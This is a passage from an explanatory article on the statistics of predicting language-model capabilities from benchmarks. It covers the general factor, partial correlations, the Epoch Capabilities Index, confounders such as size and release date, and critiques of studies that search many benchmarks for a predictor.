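Every significance test needs a null hypothesis, an assumption about what the data would look like if there were no real effect. For climate sensitivity, Caldwell and colleagues could assume that a worthless predictor has no correlation with the target. That assumption does not suit benchmarks, because a language model that does well in school science usually does well in programming and history too. Almost any benchmark therefore correlates with almost any target, so showing that a correlation is not zero establishes very little.

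### The general factor

Psychologists have known a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. He proposed a single general factor behind them. In its simplest form, with all quantities standardized, the idea is

score on benchmark i = λᵢG + eᵢ

G is the model's position on the general factor, the loading λᵢ is how strongly benchmark i depends on that factor, and eᵢ is the part specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

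*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that such a factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores across 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same figure for eight Danish-language tests. In people, the factor usually accounts for 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

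If one factor explains 75% of the variance, a typical benchmark has a loading of √0.75, or 0.87, and two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75. That is roughly twice the correlation needed for significance across 28 independent models. Ilić and Gignac still declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests were fairly similar to one another, which may have inflated the factor, and they would expect true general intelligence to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

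### Choosing a false winner

Suppose a researcher has 20 models and 50 benchmarks, and every benchmark has a true correlation of 0.80 with the target. If she tests each correlation against zero at the 5% level, all 50 will usually pass. A Bonferroni correction raises the required correlation from 0.44 to 0.68, and about 43 still pass. None of these is a false hit, because every benchmark predicts the target.

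Her mistake would be to believe that the best one is special. Fisher's transformation turns 0.80 into a z of 1.099, with a standard deviation of 1/√17, or 0.243. The largest of 50 independent errors lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, which gives

z = 1.099 + 2.25 × 0.243 = 1.65

and an r of about 0.93. The winner appears to account for 86% of the variance in the target but really accounts for 64%, the same as the other 49.

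The errors would not be fully independent in practice, because all 50 correlations use the same 20 target scores. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight benchmarks. If the benchmarks were that closely related, the highest of the 50 correlations would be about 0.90.

A held-out test would expose a worthless climate predictor, but it may not expose this error. The winning benchmark will still correlate with the target at around 0.80 in new models, and the researcher may take that as confirmation. She would need to test the losing benchmarks on the same models to find out that they do equally well. Until then, her forecast ranges will be too narrow, and she may conclude that the target depends on the particular skill her benchmark tests.

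### What a benchmark has to beat

A better null hypothesis is that the benchmark predicts the target only through the general factor. To test it, the researcher subtracts from both scores the part that the general factor predicts, then correlates what is left. The result is the partial correlation:

r_XY·G = (r_XY − r_XG r_YG) / √((1 − r_XG²)(1 − r_YG²))

Suppose a benchmark X and a target Y each correlate with the general factor at 0.90 and with each other at 0.85. The general factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them, so their partial correlation, controlling for that factor, is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. With 20 models, the partial correlation would have to exceed 0.46 to be significant. The correlation of 0.85 is overwhelming evidence that X and Y are correlated, but it gives no good reason here to prefer X to any other benchmark.

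With this null hypothesis, corrections for multiple comparisons become useful again. For 50 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the required partial correlation to 0.69, which in this example corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.94.

If the researcher estimates G from the same few benchmarks that she then compares, the remainders left after removing G must sum to roughly zero, which pushes their correlations below zero. For five benchmarks with equal loadings, the average correlation is −0.25. Krakauer removed the first principal component from five benchmarks, found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, and interpreted the negative values as a sign of specialization hidden by the general factor. The average alone is not evidence of specialization, because removing G this way would produce a similar value anyway. Individual pairs that differ strongly from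 −0.25 are more interesting, such as competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), which correlate at +0.59.

A noisy estimate of G, the general factor, causes the opposite problem. Suppose X and Y have nothing in common except G, each with a loading of 0.90, and the researcher's estimate of G correlates with its true value at 0.95. Subtracting the estimate removes only part of G, so the partial correlation between X and Y is 0.29 when it should be zero. Across 100 independent models, that would be statistically significant.

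Training compute or release date can replace G in the same formula. For forecasting, a more direct test is to make predictions for held-out models from the baseline alone, then from the baseline plus the chosen benchmark, and compare the errors.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To use the general factor as a baseline, a researcher needs a value of it for every model, although few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

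score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the sigmoid, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on some of each one's benchmarks.

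The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian method, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A few weeks earlier, *The Epoch Brief* had given 166 for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the older Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

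Ho and colleagues also tested how well their combined scale predicts time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The combined scale had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

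FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97. Anyone searching for the best predictor would have chosen it. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so a 40% test set would contain about four models. Six of the 18 benchmarks did better than the combined scale, and none of the six had more than 13 models. Ho and colleagues point out that very high correlations are much easier to get with so few models. FrontierMath looks like the false winner in the worked example, although the data cannot rule out that it really is the better predictor.

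The index has weaknesses as a baseline. A model needs only four suitable scores to enter it, so if the target is one of those, the index is partly computed from the score it is used to predict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, and their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The forum post *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the scale, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere. A straight line fitted to the index depends on that spacing.

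A single overall index also hides differences that matter for particular targets. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software benchmarks alone Astra gets 164 and Fable 167. A coding benchmark could therefore predict a programming target better than the index does, and partial correlation is one way to check.

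### Whether the general factor is only model size

Larger models trained on more text do better at nearly everything, so the general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Ryan Kearns argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis made public in February 2026. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

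Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. A curve based on parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which parameter count influences several separate capabilities. Two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one, and he concluded that the single factor had been a proxy for size.

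His results support a weaker conclusion. He got nearly the same split (41% and 37%) when he left out size but transformed the scores to allow for the sigmoid, so the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Controlling for size also lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns also predicted each subtask from the other 18, testing on the best-scoring fifth of models. The average squared error was 3.56 when he used parameter count alone and 1.47 when he used five principal components, as in an observational scaling law. The components must therefore capture more than parameter count. His own method reduced the error to 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

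Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text. Training compute would probably account for more of the general factor. Where developers publish it, a benchmark should have to predict better than both compute and the general factor.

### Scores that rise with the release date

Two quantities that both increase over time will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. The date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and 72% in GPQA. Their correlations with the date are therefore 0.69 and 0.85, so the two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.58 (0.69 × 0.85) if the date were all they had in common.

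Removing these trends weakened the general factor but did not eliminate it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 afterward. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before removal, but that seems to be the average for the set of eight benchmarks. A 90% share for five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.88, so the trend probably contributed more than his comparison suggests. Subtracting a straight line may also leave some of the trend in the scores, as it left some greenhouse warming in Cox and colleagues' Ψ.

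A held-out test on newer models does not solve this problem, because as long as models keep improving, a benchmark that shares only the trend with the target will still correctly predict that newer models do better. The researcher has to check whether the benchmark predicts which of two models from the same month will do better.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the purpose. To estimate how a finished model will do on an expensive test, a researcher can use all the information in its scores, including how advanced it is for its time. But anyone who claims that a benchmark gives early warning of a particular skill has to show that it predicts that skill better than release date alone.

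Krakauer also compared models released within shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next seven and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that capabilities are becoming more diverse as developers specialise, though he cautions that four models cannot confirm it. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would also give a first component's share of roughly 60%, so the 64% is very weak evidence for any trend.

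### Models that share data or ancestry

Language models resemble one another for reasons similar to those in climate modelling. Developers adapt the same base model in different ways, train on overlapping collections of text, or train a new model on an older one's answers (distillation). If one collection contains many programming exercises, every model trained on it may do unusually well on both a coding benchmark and a coding target. Each model would then look like separate evidence of a link between the two, even though the link came from one choice of data.

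Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

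Models of the same family do not always make more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than between them.

Some studies convert such correlations into an effective number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified the same items and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The usual formula gives

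effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) similarly found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

These figures do not give the effective number of models for a correlation between benchmarks. If all nine judges fail on the same difficult items, a majority vote will be little better than one judge, but those failures lower every judge's total score by the same amount. The totals can still differ for independent reasons, and a regression across models uses only those differences.

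For a regression, the question is whether related models depart from the general pattern together. If n models form families of m members each, an approximate formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_Xρ_Y)

where ρ_X and ρ_Y are the correlations between members of a family in the predictor and in the target, after removing the general factor. Take 60 models in 12 families of five, with both correlations at 0.8. They carry as much information as about 17 independent models, and the partial correlation needed for significance rises from 0.26 to 0.50. If families resemble one another on only one of the two quantities, nothing is lost.

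Large public leaderboards make this hard to judge. The leaderboard that Kearns used covers 64 architectures, and many of its entries are variants of the same few base models. He reports that the weakest correlation between subtasks, 0.11, is significant, but a correlation that weak needs about 320 independent models to be significant. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant entries from an earlier version of the leaderboard and kept 591 of 3,862. The same proportion would leave about 670 of Kearns's models, and some of those would still share a base model.

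### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI, this usually happens within one to three years. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By the index's formula, the expected score rises from about 25% to 72% as a model's index value goes from 140 to 150, but only from 98.7% to 99.8% as it goes from 166 to 174. On a 100-question test, chance variation in a single score would be about as large as the second increase.

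Publishers of indices respond by replacing old tests. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three older benchmarks in its index, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. This restores the differences between leading models' scores, but any relation fitted to the old index no longer holds.

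Saturation is particularly troublesome for predicting future capabilities, because the target is harder than the predictor. Models with index values from about 135 to 156 score between 10% and 90% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI. For a target with the same slope and a difficulty of 160, that range is about 150 to 170, so only models between 150 and 156 have informative scores on both. The record on the index rose from 150 to 174 in the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, and at that pace the leading models pass through a six-point range in about four months. Smaller models released later add some data points.

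The models in such a narrow range also differ little in general capability. Suppose index values across all models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each benchmark adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 5. Two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.90 across all models, but at only about 0.1 among models spread evenly over six points. A researcher who includes older models will find a strong correlation that mostly reflects the gap between old and new. If she keeps only the models with informative scores on both benchmarks, she may have fewer than ten, and the best of 50 benchmarks can then show a correlation above 0.9 even if the true correlations are small.

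## Studies that search many benchmarks for a predictor

Searches for benchmark predictors consider far fewer candidates than the 41,741 in the climate archive, but some also use far fewer models. In an extreme case, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) correlated 160 benchmark scores with 55 human ratings across four models. Other researchers train hundreds of small models themselves, so they can produce new data to test a predictor.

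### 160 benchmarks and four models

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether cheap automatic benchmarks could replace expensive human ratings. They used the four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers averaged these preferences into 55 ratings per model, for uses such as coding, factual questions and safety. They then correlated every rating with every benchmark, which gave 8,800 correlations, each based on four data points, one per model.

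With four independent models, a correlation must reach an absolute value of 0.95 to be significant in a single test, and about 440 of 8,800 unrelated pairs would exceed that by chance. For any one human rating, on average one of 160 unrelated benchmarks would have an absolute correlation above 0.994. A Bonferroni correction for all 8,800 pairs would require 0.999994. Having many annotators doesn't help, because it makes each rating more precise without adding models.

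The researchers also calculated two rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. With four models, neither can reach significance. Two of the 24 possible orders (the same order and its exact reverse) give a perfect correlation, so the p-value is never below 2/24, or 8.3%.

The four models are not independent either. They come from one family and differ mainly in size, so any two scores that rise with size will correlate. For example, a score proportional to parameter count and a score proportional to the logarithm of parameter count have a correlation of 0.96 across these four models. The previous section recommends controlling for size, but this is not practical with so few models because a partial correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant.

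Schaeffer and colleagues found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with most human ratings. This is good evidence that larger Llama 2 models do better on both, but very weak evidence that any particular benchmark tracks human preferences. They ranked the benchmarks by their average correlation with the human ratings, and a test of whether a model accepts correction came second. They explained this result by saying that users value this ability, but they offered the explanation after seeing the ranking. Averaging over 55 ratings does not make the ranking much more reliable, since all 55 depend on the same four models.

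Human ratings for safety and for two kinds of adversarial prompt correlated negatively with most benchmarks. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. But if most benchmark scores rise with model size, a rating that falls with size will correlate negatively with nearly all of them. In that case, more than a hundred negative correlations would be evidence of only one trend across four models.

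They also decomposed the table of correlations and found only three independent patterns, which they interpret as underlying dimensions of performance. Any table of correlations across four models has at most three such patterns, because subtracting the average leaves three dimensions, so random numbers would also produce three.

To predict the human ratings, Schaeffer and colleagues used all the benchmarks instead of picking the best ones, so that selection could not bias the test. They fitted a linear regression and cross-validated it by leaving out one of the four models at a time. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings, but they warn against reading too much into this because the sample is so small, and they draw no strong conclusions about individual benchmarks.

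The test is easier to pass than it appears. With about 150 benchmarks and three models, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the standard choice is the set with the smallest weights. The prediction for the fourth model is a weighted mix of the other three models' ratings. The benchmark scores determine the proportions, which are the same for coding and safety ratings, so the regression cannot show which benchmark best predicts each rating.

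Model size could determine the proportions just as well. On a logarithmic scale, 34 billion parameters is 57% of the way from 13 billion to 70 billion, so a simple forecast of the 34-billion model's rating is 43% of the 13-billion model's rating plus 57% of the 70-billion model's. The main results include no comparison with such a baseline and no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Proxy tasks for abilities that small models lack

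Developers would like to use small models to predict how well a large model will do on difficult tasks before they pay for it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from small models. If every small model scores at the level of guessing on a task, those scores do not vary, so nothing can correlate with them.

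Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, propose forecasting performance on a target task from proxy tasks, which are easier tasks that small models can already do and whose scores correlate with the target's among existing models. Their example target is tool use, such as calling functions or browsing the web. They take candidate benchmarks from public leaderboards and choose those whose scores are most similar to the target's across models. They then keep those that give stable results in groups of small models and combine the scores into a forecast.

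Before comparing tasks, Zhang and colleagues standardize the scores twice, first across models for each task and then across tasks for each model. The second step removes most of a model's general ability from its scores and keeps its relative strengths. For example, if a model is 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 standard deviations above average on three tasks, subtracting its own average leaves −0.2, 0 and 0.2. They are therefore searching for tasks that share something more specific with tool use than the general factor, much as if they had used partial correlations. They present the step only as a way to make scores from different models comparable.

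They also check how stable the choice of tasks is by repeatedly drawing a random subset of the models, ranking the tasks again and counting how many of the top tasks stay at the top. They use this to decide which type of correlation to rely on, which is reasonable, but stability is weak evidence that the chosen tasks are good predictors. Suppose every candidate task's scores are random and each draw keeps 80% of the models. The correlations in the subset will still resemble those in the full set, because most of the models are the same. About two-thirds of the top tenth of the candidates will stay in the top tenth, although none can predict anything.

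Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between predicted and actual tool use. Because of the general factor, a forecast based on general ability alone might correlate just as strongly. Evidence that the search helped would be that the selected tasks predict tool use in new models better than the average of all the candidate tasks.

Researchers have also looked for a small set of tasks that can replace a large collection. BIG-bench contains more than 200 tasks. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Qinyuan Ye and colleagues searched it for a "small-bench", the subset that best predicts a model's results on the whole collection. There are about 55 trillion ways to choose eight tasks from 200, so if a subset fits existing models very well, much of that fit may be due to chance.

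Ye and colleagues evaluated subsets on new model families, which guards against this. They found a subset as informative as BIG-bench Hard and a third of the size. Their target was easier to predict than an emergent ability, because it included the selected tasks and many similar ones.

### Ranking training data with small models

Predicting some emergent abilities may not require a proxy task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a central dispute over whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from how researchers score the task. Under accuracy scoring, a model gets no credit for a wrong answer, even if it gives the right answer a much higher probability than a smaller model does. Measuring that probability can reveal progress before accuracy starts to rise.

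In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on predicting which of two collections of training text would produce the better large model. Publicly available models are poorly suited to this question because they differ in data, design and training method at the same time, so the researchers trained their own. They used 25 collections, or recipes, and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models, though they stopped many of the repeat runs early.

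They evaluated the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the researchers counted how often the recipe that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters:

decision accuracy = correctly predicted pairs / all pairs

Ranking the recipes by the ten-benchmark average of models with 150 million parameters identified the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each recipe appears in 24 pairs, so the result of a random ranking varies more than 300 separate coin tosses would, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points instead of 3. Some recipes are also closely related, including five versions of the Dolma 1.7 collection. Even if the 25 recipes were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the standard deviation would be about 12 points, and 80% would still be unlikely by chance.

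Magnusson and colleagues compared simply ranking recipes at a single size with eight kinds of scaling law, which extrapolate each recipe's performance from models of several sizes. They tried up to 176 set-ups in total, using different combinations of sizes. None made better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. Choosing the best of so many set-ups would normally favour the scaling laws, so this result is more convincing. The comparison was slightly uneven, however, because the simple ranking used the average accuracy over three seeds, while each scaling law had only one attempt.

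Some benchmarks were much harder to predict than others. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the researchers could make useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. Results on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict at every size. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were no better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models.

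The researchers then compared five ways of scoring the small models, including accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. At small sizes, this probability was at least as good a predictor as accuracy. Using it raised decision accuracy from roughly chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, where predictions of the large models' accuracy stayed close to chance.

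Magnusson and colleagues compared the scoring methods and reported the results on the same 25 recipes, so there was some selection. They could also adjust each probability for answer length in two ways, which makes about ten options. The best of ten worthless methods would typically have a decision accuracy of about 61%, well below 80%. Selection alone therefore cannot explain the improvement in programming, though it may have exaggerated smaller differences between methods.

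### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would support reliable decisions. They define the signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the variation in one model's scores over the last few saved versions, or checkpoints, of its training run, also divided by the average. They then calculate

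signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

For example, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056). But the noise was 0.004 for MMLU and 0.01 for CommonsenseQA, so their signal-to-noise ratios are about 13.5 and 5.6. A difference between two models on MMLU is therefore less likely than one on CommonsenseQA to come from the checkpoint at which training happened to stop.

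The study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, but 120 of those models are checkpoints, the last 30 from each of four training runs. The researchers measured decision accuracy on the models from *DataDecide*, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy.

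Heineman and colleagues tried 22 definitions of signal and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. They did not test that choice on a separate set of benchmarks, but the choice probably made little difference. The chosen definition explained 56.9% of the variance, and the ordinary standard deviation divided by the average explained 56.6%. There is also a good statistical reason to expect the relation, since a ranking is more likely to hold when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise.

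They also used the signal-to-noise ratio to shorten benchmarks. They ranked the subjects in MMLU by this ratio and added them one at a time, then compared the results with adding subjects in random order. The best 16 subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full benchmark. On AutoBencher, a set of questions generated by a language model, six subjects raised decision accuracy by 5 points. The ranking did not depend on which recipe won at the larger size, so this search was safer than choosing the subjects with the highest decision accuracy. But choosing the cutoffs of 16 and six after seeing the results would exaggerate the gain somewhat.

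A larger problem is that shortening the benchmark also changes the target, because the study's decision accuracy uses the same benchmark to rank both the small and the large models. The shorter MMLU is therefore better at predicting results on the shorter MMLU, but it may not be better at predicting results on the full version.

The same problem affects the study's most striking improvement. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, a measure based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, decision accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 51% to 90%. Magnusson and colleagues had found that probabilities did not help predict accuracy in mathematics, but that decision accuracy exceeded 80% when they also scored the large models by probability. The rise to 90% probably comes largely from predicting an easier target. Developers still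 lack a good predictor of which model will solve more problems.

Predicting exact scores also had mixed results. When the researchers used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model, the error was 39% of the true score for GSM8K, compared with 4% for MMLU. Using bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it from 8% to 28% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. These errors are all for one large model, so they are little evidence of how well the method would work for another.

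Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may also be a sign of badly made questions. Another team had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so two unrelated groups of 20 would share about seven subjects on average, and would share ten or more about 8% of the time. The idea is plausible, but this overlap is only weak evidence for it.

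### Tests on models outside the search

The table compares these studies with BenchPress, the 2026 method for filling in missing benchmark scores. Other recent work on forecasting with small models or indirect measures includes *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

| Study | Candidates | Models and families | Selection rule | Correction for the search | Held-out test and baseline |
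|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 160 benchmarks for each of 55 ratings | 4 models, 1 family | Rank by average correlation; predict from all benchmarks | None in the main analysis | Leave out one of four models; no simple baseline in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leaderboard benchmarks | Public models with leaderboard scores | Similarity to the target, then stability in small models | Resampling, which does not adjust for the number of candidates | Strong correlation reported for tool use |
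| Ye and colleagues | Subsets of more than 200 tasks | Models with BIG-bench results | Best recovery of the full results | Evaluation on new families | New families; matched BIG-bench Hard with a third of the tasks |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 5 scoring methods; 8 kinds of scaling law | 1,050 models, 25 recipes, 1 basic design | Highest decision accuracy | None | Larger models, same recipes; no scaling law beat simple ranking |
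| Heineman and colleagues | 22 definitions of signal; subjects within 2 benchmarks | 465 models and checkpoints, including 73 public models from 11 families | Best correlation with decision accuracy; highest signal-to-noise ratio | None | Larger models, same recipes; beat the full benchmarks, but on a changed target |
| BenchPress | 133 benchmarks | 84 public models | Use every available score | No single predictor selected | Same table of models; beat an observational scaling law |

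None of these results clearly shows that a benchmark found by searching predicts a fixed target on entirely new models better than a simple baseline does. Ye and colleagues' subset comes closest, but it only matched a well-known selection. BenchPress cannot show this because it does not select a predictor.

Researchers who use public models have to wait for new families before they can run such a test, but those who train their own small models can run it whenever they have the computing time. They could choose a scoring method on 15 of the 25 recipes and test it on the other ten, although a worthless method would still have a decision accuracy above 74% about one time in 40. Training models on more recipes would make the test more precise, but it is expensive. The original 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

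Like climate ensembles built from a single model, controlled experiments cannot show whether a relation holds for models that are built differently. All 1,050 models in the experiment share the same basic design and ratio of training text to model size, so new random seeds and recipes can show only whether a relation arose by chance within this group. The largest of these models also used less than 1% of the training compute of Llama-2-7B, so testing the relation for the most capable models would still require results from those models.
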